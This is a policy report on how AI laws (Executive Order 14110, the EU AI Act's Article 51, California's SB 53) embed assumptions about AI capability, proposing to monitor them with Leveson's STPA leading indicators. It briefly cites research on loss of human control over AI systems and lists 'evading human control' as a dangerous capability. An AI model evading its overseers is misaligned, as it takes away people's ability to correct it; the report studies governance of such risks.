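# Monitoring the Assumptions About AI Capability Written into AI Laws

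## What AI rules take for granted

Laws about artificial intelligence rest on beliefs about the technology. A legislature that puts extra duties on models trained with very large amounts of computing power is assuming that danger rises with computing power. If it expects those duties to fall on a handful of rich companies, it is also assuming that only such companies can build these models. In this report, a premise is something about AI that must be true for a legal rule to work as intended, whether or not the text states it. A premise can stop being true while the rule stays in force. Safety engineers face the same problem with the assumptions behind their safeguards. One of their methods gives each assumption a warning sign, a date for checking it and a planned response. It grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP. No published programme appears to apply the whole method to an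 AI statute.

### The 10^26 line

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. One provision told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This is roughly a large model, trained on broad data, that performs well at tasks that threaten national security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

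It is hard to establish any of this about a model that nobody has trained yet, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

No model on the market had crossed the general line at the time, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The line was almost five times that amount. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap was equal to about a year of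 growth at that rate.

It took somewhat longer than that to close. As of July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, though one model had probably passed the lower biological line. Early the next year, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above the general line. Companies could still have to report, because the order also covered planned training. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", as quoted by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

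On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it fifty-ninth among 78 measures to be revoked. In the preamble, Trump criticises diversity programmes, open borders, climate policy and regulation in general, but makes no finding about AI or computing power. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, which was trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. It was the first model above the threshold in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

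The number stayed the same for just under fifteen months while the technology caught up with it. The order instructed Commerce to define the conditions and update them "as needed on a regular basis", but it set no date for updates and no criterion for deciding when one was needed.

After the order was revoked, California, New York and Illinois adopted the same 10^26 threshold in their own laws. In 2023 no model on the market had exceeded it. By the time California's governor signed the first of these laws in September 2025, at least one had, Grok 3, which was released seven months earlier, so the same number now covered existing models as well as future ones. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

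Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the original choice to set a threshold above every existing model. If dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in models of unprecedented scale, it argues, a government should have those models tested when they arrive. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, criticizes this approach as precaution based on a belief about what future computing power will bring, and she finds no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other figure. Both seem right. A threshold set below the scale at which models become dangerous is useful, but whoever sets it needs a reason to think the danger begins there.

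### The vocabulary

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on the kind of numbers computers use to approximate decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. Policy writing often confuses the two. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out "FLOPs" as operations per second in a passage about totals. Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half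 days, if it ran at its theoretical maximum, but real training runs are slower.

There is no settled rule for what to count as training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The EU's approach also counts later work such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Developers often publish no figure, so outsiders have to infer one. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5, while Epoch AI gives 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and marks the estimate as low-precision.

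A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American one is 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) fall between the two thresholds, and Grok 3 is above both.

A general-purpose model has many different uses because its developer trained it on broad data. GPT-4 can draft a letter or write a program, whereas a spam filter only sorts mail. American texts mostly call such systems foundation models, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats the two terms as equivalent.

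The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date, so it rises as models improve. Bommasani and colleagues counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3 among the frontier models of March 2025. By April 2026 the White House was worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS. Some definitions use compute as a substitute for capability. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out, so the threshold rises as newer models use more compute, whereas a statute that defines a frontier model as anything above 10^26 FLOP sets a fixed threshold.

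Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access. Google's Gemma 7B is open, for example, and its Gemini 1.5 is closed. The distinction matters to lawmakers because a developer can monitor or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open one. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report who possessed a model's weights and how they protected them, a requirement based on the assumption that the weights would be kept private.

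Three US states and the European Union now have statutes aimed at the most capable general-purpose models:

- The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and puts it in a stricter tier.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes developers of frontier models disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm.
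- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.
- Illinois' SB 315, the newest of the four, resembles the other two state laws but makes outside evaluation compulsory.

### How a premise can be wrong

Some premises are false on the day the rule takes effect. Hooker points out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data they have memorised, and that both effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP. A government that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to control those harms would have been mistaken from the start. Executive Order 14110 named weapons, hacking and loss of control instead, so this evidence does not show that its premise was false. Nobody could have had data on those dangers from models above the threshold, because no such models were on the market.

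Other premises are true, or true enough, at first but become false as circumstances change. A threshold on training compute is based on the premise that training largely determines how capable a model will be. But a developer can also use compute for inference, the running of a finished model, by letting it work longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its inference compute is increased ten-thousandfold. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the ten-thousandfold increase is realistic, because OpenAI demonstrated o3 using that much more compute than its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

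Better methods have the same effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. Had that rate held for the three years from October 2023, the compute needed for a given result would have halved four times, and a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would now take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should design definitions that can be updated quickly and regularly.

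Some premises cannot be tested, sometimes because their wording is too vague. Executive Order 14110 covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks at a high level, but its definition gives no measure of "easily" or "high". Company rules have the same problem. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* calls a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework concerning a fivefold acceleration of AI progress "hardly falsifiable", because a speed-up of that size over several months might fall within the error of current measurements.

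In other cases the wording is clear enough, but outsiders can't see the evidence. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The think tank IAPS explains that a classified benchmarking process will determine which models are covered. Outsiders will therefore have no way to check whether the process identifies the dangerous ones. Compute thresholds have a milder form of this problem. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, they depend on figures that developers report about themselves, and no one has tested how reliable such reporting is when a company wants to cheat.

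No statute sorts premises this way, but the distinction is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A legislature can fix a premise that was false from the start by amending the rule once. If a premise could become false later, someone must monitor it for as long as the rule lasts. Monitoring an untestable premise is useless until someone either restates it so that an observation could count against it or provides access to the evidence.

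### Claims of fact and choices of value

Evidence can contradict a premise but not a policy goal, which is a choice about what to protect and how much to give up for it. "The state should stop non-experts from getting help with biological weapons" is a goal. "Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are the ones likely to give such help" is a premise. If a small model turned out to give expert assistance with pathogens, that would be evidence against the premise, but it would not weaken the case for the goal.

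Hooker similarly divides governance into estimating where a risk comes from and agreeing on a proportionate response. Her example of failing at the estimate is the plague in the 1300s, when physicians did not know that rats carried the disease. For a failure to respond, she cites the London fire of 1666, when the authorities hesitated even though Londoners knew their city was burning.

Executive Order 14110 ended because of a change in goals. According to CSIS, the new administration wanted to win a race with China and saw regulation as an obstacle. The administration did not claim that the order's 10^26 compute threshold was wrong, and data on training compute could not have settled the disagreement.

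A threshold usually mixes a question of fact, where a model falls, with a question of what the lawmaker wants, how many models are too many. This makes arguments about thresholds hard to follow. Hooker notes that a line set too low covers too many models and one set too high has no practical effect. Maldonado counts the projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 against the present definitions, because she thinks that exceptional rules should apply to a small group of models and that the original line was meant for a handful. Someone who wanted every model of GPT-4's power supervised would welcome the same projection. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to state the outcome they want before choosing a threshold, and to keep the ability to change both its value and its metric. The reporting provisions of Executive Order 14110 didn't specify how many models or companies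 they were supposed to cover, so the count alone could never have shown that the line had failed.

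## The theory: warning signs drawn from assumptions

Engineers who certify aircraft and chemical plants need a way to find out when an assumption behind a design stops being true after the design is in service. Executive Order 14110 left this problem unsolved. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015), a professor of aeronautics at MIT, works out a detailed answer based on STAMP, her theory of why accidents happen.

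### Safety as a control problem

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents in terms of constraints, the limits a system must stay within. Aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, for example, and a reactive chemical must stay below a certain temperature. An accident happens when the people and equipment in charge of a constraint fail to enforce it. Older accident models trace a disaster back along a chain of failures, such as a valve that sticks, an operator who misses it, and a tank that overflows. In STAMP, an accident can happen even if no part breaks, because parts that each work as specified can still interact in ways the designers never controlled.

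Enforcement works as a loop. A controller (a person, program or organisation) takes control actions that change or restrict the thing it controls. It then receives feedback, such as sensor readings or audit reports, and chooses its next action using a process model, which is its picture of how the controlled thing works and what state it is in.

A thermostat has all of these parts. Switching the boiler on is its control action, and the thermometer reading is its feedback. Its process model is that the room is as warm as the thermometer indicates and that the boiler will warm it further. If someone puts a lamp beside the thermometer, the thermostat will leave the room cold even though every component works.

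Leveson finds that accidents in complex systems often come from this kind of mismatch. Operators at BP's Texas City refinery believed the liquid in one tank was below the danger level, and the tank had no sensors above its maximum fill level to show otherwise. On the Mars Polar Lander, the opening parachute caused noise in the landing-leg sensors, which the software registered as a touchdown, so it shut off the descent engines too early.

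Control loops also stack in levels. Operators run the equipment, managers direct the operators, and a government agency oversees the company. Each level acts on the one below and depends on it for information. Leveson's diagram of the Macondo oil well, which blew out in 2010, shows these levels, from the workers who logged the drilling mud and sealed the borehole up to the government agency.

### From hazards to indicators

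Companies have long looked for signs that an accident is coming, and most have relied on general measures such as the maintenance backlog or the number of small leaks. In *Developing System-Based Leading Indicators for Proactive Risk Management*, a thesis supervised by Leveson, Khawaji (2012) found that the chemical industry's indicators mostly recorded incidents after they had happened. Telling staff to watch for weak signals doesn't help much either, because any plant produces many odd signals that lead to nothing, and people can usually pick out the important ones only in hindsight (Leveson 2013, *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry*).

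Leveson took some of the ideas and vocabulary for her alternative from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research organisation, had developed mainly to help the US Army make medium- and long-term plans under uncertainty. James Dewar published a book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, in 2002. Leveson added a way of finding the assumptions in an engineered system.

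That search begins with a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control loops and ask how each control action could become unsafe. A controller may fail to act, take a harmful action, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The analysts work out what could cause each possibility, then write down the assumptions that any safeguard against those causes depends on.

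Leveson's main example is TCAS, a collision-avoidance device carried by most commercial aircraft. It picks up signals from nearby aircraft and, if one is on a collision course, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Its designers required it to work for aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft fly at no more than 600. They also required it to handle 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, because they assumed that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would get no denser over the next 20 years. Many of TCAS's calculations depend on this density figure. Unlike the order's 10^26 threshold, the figure came with a reason and a period over which it was supposed to hold, so someone could check it.

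The next step is to judge whether each assumption is vulnerable, meaning that it could plausibly fail during the system's life. Leveson prefers this to estimating a probability because, she argues, estimates for new technology are based on little history, and engineers use low ones to dismiss hazards before anyone has studied the causes. For example, the assumed rate for the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787 was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000, almost 400 times as often. Judging vulnerability needs only two categories, possible and impossible. A meteorite striking an aircraft is technically possible, but so implausible that she would treat it as impossible.

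Leveson concedes that plausibility may just be another name for likelihood, though she thinks people make fewer mistakes when they don't have to invent a number. For AI, the larger problem is that the plausibility test may exclude almost nothing, because nearly any belief about a technology that changes this fast could plausibly fail during a law's lifetime. Priorities would then have to depend mostly on her other criterion, how bad the consequences of a failure would be.

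Once the analysts know which assumptions are vulnerable, they can plan shaping actions, which are taken in advance to keep an assumption true. For instance, if a tank's safety depends on staying dry, engineers can put a drying agent inside. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption failing anyway. To find them, planners imagine the failure and ask what they could do now to prepare. Leveson's examples of hedging actions include audits of whether operators still follow the procedures that the designers counted on.

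Some changes are foreseeable, such as new construction next to a plant. A signpost is a foreseeable change with a response already planned. Assumption checking is broader: it tests whether a system's assumptions still hold while the system is running, so it can also catch changes that nobody foresaw.

A leading indicator is the warning sign itself. It shows that an assumption has failed or is weakening. Leveson wants every indicator to come with:

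- the assumption it belongs to;
- how someone will check it;
- when they will check it;
- what they will do if the assumption has failed.

Her example is NASA, which set up an Independent Technical Authority to review safety decisions after losing the space shuttle *Columbia*. The authority could work only if engineers brought their decisions to it, and they might start working around the reviews if these became slow. The time taken per review is therefore a good indicator. Someone is responsible for recording it, and if it rises significantly, NASA investigates why and changes the process.

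### Überlingen, 2002

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, the kind of accident TCAS was meant to prevent. When a collision threatens, the pilots' response depends on TCAS, the air traffic controller, and the airline that wrote their procedures and trained them. TCAS had no practical way of sending its instructions to the controller, who could unknowingly contradict them. The designers dealt with this by making a rule that the pilot would follow TCAS immediately, whatever the controller said, while the co-pilot reported the TCAS instruction by radio. Airlines would train their crews to do this.

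Leveson lists the assumptions that failed. The Swiss centre handling the aircraft should have had two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done this at night. The pilots should have obeyed TCAS when it contradicted the controller, but nobody had checked whether crews had broken this rule before. The airline involved should have been training its pilots to obey TCAS, but it had not done so for a long time. Either nobody was responsible for ensuring this training took place, or whoever was responsible wasn't doing it. Maintenance work had also disabled the sound that warned the controller of a conflict between aircraft. If he had known, he could have changed how he worked.

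At least two of these assumptions were false well before the collision, and someone could have found this out by checking the night roster and the airline's training. Such checks take little effort, but somebody has to be assigned to make them. The case is weaker evidence that the warning signs would have predicted an accident, because Leveson chose it knowing how it ended and doesn't count the control centres that broke the same staffing rule without a collision.

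Detecting a problem is also not enough. The 1984 release of toxic gas at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, was one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Auditors had identified most of the dangerous practices two years earlier, but the company never made sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant shut down the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. Khawaji also notes that investigations often find that people knew about many of the problems beforehand. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Unsafe at any AUC* after reviewing disasters including Chernobyl and the *Challenger* explosion, and blame social, political and economic pressures for the failure to act.

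Leveson wants the response decided before an assumption fails, because people tend to play down a warning that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals, a habit psychologists call defensive avoidance. If they have already agreed what to do, they have less room to argue that the warning doesn't count. She also suggests that an independent organisation may have to do the monitoring and hold the power to act, since a project manager with a deadline has a motive to overlook problems.

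Independence doesn't guarantee that the checks will be useful. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. An example would be a list of assumptions that someone reviews each year but that never changes a decision.

### How good is the evidence?

Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried one version of the method at a drinking-water treatment plant. Their technique, EWaSAP, adds steps to STPA in which analysts specify what data would reveal a broken assumption and what kind of sensor could detect it. According to Leveson, they found 43 warning signs, and the plant was already using six of them. Managers and staff thought 14 signs were important enough to add to their safety system.

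The structured search found warning signs that experienced operators had not been watching. But the plant left out most of the signs the search found, and Leveson reports no evidence about whether the 14 it adopted ever gave a useful warning. Staff judged the signs important, which doesn't show that they predict accidents.

The NASA evidence suggests that the workload is manageable. When the agency was designing the Independent Technical Authority, Leveson and colleagues used an early version of her approach to analyse it and listed 250 potential risks. The shuttle programme was already collecting 600 metrics a month, and most of the 250 risks needed no continual monitoring because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them.

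Leveson's list has fewer items than the 600 metrics, but that doesn't make it better, because it lists risks rather than metrics. According to Leveson, none of the 600 metrics helped to predict the loss of *Columbia* or revealed that the programme was becoming more dangerous. That counts against collecting data in the hope that some of it will be useful. We can't tell from this whether her list would have done better, since she and her colleagues drew it up after the accident.

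Leveson also recorded the assumptions behind TCAS while taking part in its certification, and says this did not take unreasonable effort. She calls that experience "anecdotal" and asks for more careful evaluations. The same caution applies to the other two cases, in which people who had developed a version of the method applied it themselves. A real test would compare similar plants with and without the method over many years, since major accidents are rare. Leveson criticises probabilistic risk assessment for lacking scientific validation, but her own method lacks it too. The published results support only the claim that the procedure is feasible and finds warning signs practitioners have missed.

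### Published uses on AI

Researchers have already applied STPA to AI, mostly to the systems themselves and the organisations that build or operate them. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three cases, including a tool for predicting sepsis in premature babies and a text-to-image generator. They found that its steps could be used with a few adaptations.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways a human controller could lose control of an AI system in operation. Its detailed analysis excludes the management and regulatory layers above that controller, but it lists "AI development outpacing regulation" as a cause of trouble. In one of its scenarios, regulators give the company running the system no usable safety limits.

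Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study a generic frontier developer that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They draw the boundary of their system around the company. They use laws to establish what such a company has to do, but they do not analyse the regulator as a controller.

The study that comes closest to modelling lawmakers concerns a much simpler technology. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined Avola, a program that Dutch caseworkers use when deciding who qualifies for welfare. It applies written legal rules and doesn't learn from data. With the help of city staff, ombudsmen's researchers and campaign groups, they mapped the system upwards from the caseworker to the city council, the interior ministry and both houses of parliament. Their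 accident scenarios involve the caseworker, the complaints procedure, the ombudsman and legal action by outside groups. None of them depends on members of parliament being wrong about technology.

None of these studies examines a regulator or legislature as a controller whose own beliefs about AI could be wrong. The method does not rule this out, since Leveson includes government agencies in her control structures and counts flawed regulatory decisions among the causes that STPA can find.

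### A legislature in the loop

The mapping below extends Leveson's definitions to an AI law. It has two loops, one above the other.

| Part of the loop | Legislature over regulator | Regulator over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | The regulator's work | Training, protecting and releasing models |
| Control actions | Statutes, budgets, deadlines | Demands for information, technical rules, fines |
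| Feedback | Agency reports, hearings, outside research | Company filings, incident reports, inspections |
| Process model | Beliefs about where the danger lies and who can create it | Beliefs about which models exist, what they can do and who holds the weights |

For Executive Order 14110, the president takes the legislature's place and the Department of Commerce is the regulator. The belief that danger begins somewhere above 10^26 operations is part of the process model in the upper loop. A premise is a part of such a model that the drafters have written into a rule.

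A law retains its drafters' assumptions until someone amends it or uses a power to update it, whereas a thermostat measures the temperature repeatedly. Delay is therefore a bigger problem for laws than for most engineered systems. Carlucci and colleagues describe a failure in which a controller correctly detects that it must act, but its decision procedure takes so long that the action no longer works. A legislature that needs two years to amend a threshold could easily fail in this way.

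In her analysis of NASA, Leveson lists what could go wrong with the technical standards that the agency's chief engineer was responsible for. There might be no standards, or inadequate ones. Outside pressure might weaken them over time, or they might stay the same while circumstances changed. Each of these could also happen to an AI law, and the last happened to the 10^26 threshold.

The mapping also shows a weakness in using one threshold for two purposes. The order's threshold decided which models developers had to report, and so which models Commerce would hear about. If a model trained with 10^25 operations had turned out to be dangerous, the premise would have been false, but the developer would have had no duty under the general threshold to report the evidence. At Texas City the sensors couldn't measure above the maximum fill level, where the danger began. The order had the opposite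 gap, because it required no reports from below its general threshold. To test this premise, a government would need some information about models that the law doesn't cover.

The order contained parts of Leveson's programme. Commerce could change the technical conditions, which would have hedged against the threshold becoming outdated, but the order set no signpost for when to do so. The first model to cross 10^26 would have been an obvious signpost, since anyone could foresee it and plan a review. A rule requiring companies to protect their weights would be a shaping action, because it helps to keep true the assumption that dangerous models stay under their developers' control.

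### Where the mapping strains

Engineers can record their assumptions as they design. A statute has many authors, and two legislators may vote for the same clause based on different assumptions. Nobody has to record which assumptions mattered, so anyone who lists them later must infer some from the text, and different people will infer different ones. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that, even for a single company, analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider the method valuable because it makes such judgements open to audit.

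Something similar happened when de Troya and colleagues asked people to fill in the map of Avola. City staff added the political bodies, while campaigners added other routes for complaints. The ombudsmen's researchers added the least, and one of them said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. De Troya and colleagues conclude that such maps are political because someone decides what to include. A list of a law's premises would be political too. It would be more credible if people with opposing interests drew it up and tied each premise to a particular clause.

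Disagreement about a law's purpose is harder to handle, because STPA starts by naming the losses to prevent. Rismani and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally used it where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. Because people don't agree about AI, Rismani and colleagues treat all potential harms as valid. That is reasonable for making a complete list of hazards, but a legislature has to choose which losses to prevent, and one member may see a company's months of testing before a release as a safeguard while another sees them as a loss.

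If a law's assumptions are kept separate from its goals, someone who rejects a goal can still check whether the law's threshold would serve it. But the monitoring is still exposed to politics, because a government that has abandoned the goal has little reason to pay for the checks.

The most serious problem is that the regulated companies supply much of the feedback. The same arrangement has failed badly in aviation. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem for the 737 MAX-8. The company told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. Pilots were not told about important differences in the new aircraft, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

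Public information about frontier developers also has gaps. When Carlucci and colleagues reviewed company safety frameworks and the laws that apply to them, they found four control actions with no named person or team to carry them out. Two of these, assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries, correspond to legal duties. They also found that the documents named someone with authority to expand a model's deployment, but no one with authority to reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have filled these roles without saying so, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

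Even a completed form may contain little feedback. The Dutch city's register recorded that officials had carried out a fundamental-rights assessment of Avola. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the document, they found that officials had answered a question about error metrics by writing that mistakes were too marginal to quantify.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summary figures and give their full operational data, in confidence, to an auditor such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could then compare a company's claims with its records. This would improve feedback from developers the law already covers, but it would reveal nothing about a dangerous model built by a company the law doesn't cover.

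## Evidence from legal texts: the premises in frontier AI laws

Legislators rarely record their assumptions, so a reader has to infer them from the text. The procedure below adapts Leveson's search to legislation.

### Working backwards from a provision

A premise of a legal provision is an assumption about AI that, if wrong, would defeat the provision's purpose even if every company fully complied. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they release it. Taken alone, this requirement works only if models pose no serious danger before release. If a model did serious damage inside the company a month earlier, the public would learn of the danger too late, even though the developer had missed no deadline.

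The next step is to check whether lawmakers put the belief in writing. The first place to look is the definitions, because they turn beliefs about AI into legal categories. EU laws also open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give reasons for the articles but impose no duties of their own. American bills often open with findings, which do a similar job. Evidence outside the text includes governors' memos, earlier drafts and sponsors' statements. For example, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that a federal bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, which is a premise about how many such companies there are.

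A premise is silent if the rule depends on it but nobody wrote it down. Silent premises are easy to invent, so the list includes only those that would keep the law from serving its purpose if they were false.

The list also excludes goals, such as SB 53's goal of guarding against "catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

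### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models go into the Act's stricter tier. Its wording has not changed since adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A model belongs in the tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII. As a shortcut, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

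Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Recital 111 repeats this definition and gives the drafters' purpose, which is to put extra duties only on models that could cause systemic risk.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act states the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A model can also be classified as posing systemic risk because of its reach in the EU market. A model with ordinary capabilities and modest reach that caused harm across the Union would contradict the premise.

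The Act also depends on training compute indicating capability. In Recital 111, the drafters cautiously call compute "one of the relevant approximations". They tie that judgement to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, so it belongs to a particular time, like the traffic figure behind TCAS. Under the recital, thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Evidence that compute is only weakly related to capability would therefore be enough to show that the premise fails.

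The number itself has less support. The recital calls for "an initial threshold" but does not explain the choice of 10^25, so the assumption that the top tier starts around that number is unstated.

The definition and the presumption can also come to cover different models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the presumption's threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 46 times that much compute, yet the Act still presumes that a model just above the threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition and the presumption can keep covering the same models only if the Commission updates the threshold, which it can do through delegated acts, measures that change specified parts of an EU law.

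A relative definition also rests on the unstated premise that a model stops being a systemic concern once better models overtake it. This is plausible for some dangers. If banks use the newest models to repair their software, an older model may find no vulnerabilities left to exploit. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after its successor comes out. The fixed threshold happens to cover this gap for large models, since a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above it regardless of its age.

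Another unstated premise is behind the compute count in Recital 111, which works best if a model's capabilities are settled by deployment. The count covers the compute that developers use to improve a model before deployment, including for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but leaves out the inference compute that users consume later. Annex XIII partly fills this gap, because its criteria include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

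The law also depends on evaluations revealing high-impact capabilities, but its drafters acknowledged in Recital 111 that people might understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. If evaluators miss a dangerous ability in a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the model reaches the market outside the strict tier, and the Commission may have to learn about the ability from the model's users.

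The closed-weights premise is unstated in both Article 51 and Recital 111. The extra duties fall on the provider, the company that places the model on the market. Testing before release is useful whatever happens to the weights afterwards, but the provider can correct or withdraw a model later only if it still controls every copy. The closest the recital comes to stating the premise is its suggestion that thresholds could take into account how a provider will place its model on the market.

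The familiar belief that there are only a few leading developers fails the test and comes off the list, because Article 51 doesn't depend on it. If fifty companies trained models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission would need more staff, but all their models would still be in the tier the drafters intended for dangerous models.

### California: compute and revenue

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) still gave both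 figures in late November 2026.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only large developers must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and, usually every three months, send the state a summary of any risks they have assessed from using their models internally.

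In finding (k), California's legislators called for a law that follows the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim depends on the few-developers premise, because if small companies could afford training runs above 10^26 operations, the law would burden them too. In finding (n), the legislators added that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. They were unusually open in admitting that a premise could stop being true, but they didn't identify any event that would show this had happened.

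Compute gets no such treatment. None of the sixteen findings mentions it, so the belief that 10^26 operations marks the frontier is silent.

The law uses revenue as a proxy for resources. In the clause on reviewing the definitions, the legislators explain that "large frontier developer" should cover "well-resourced frontier developers". They assume, without stating it, that a well-resourced developer will have high revenue. But a laboratory funded by investors could train a leading model while earning very little. It would have to publish the model's languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

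The closed-weights premise is in the definition of a developer, who must have used the computing power in question or intend to use it. If a company publishes its weights, someone who downloads them and removes the safeguards with a little more training appears to fall outside the law. SB 53 includes a shaping action, since large developers' frameworks must cover the security of "unreleased model weights". But it provides a poor warning sign, because theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government steals a company's weights, the company has no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone gets hurt.

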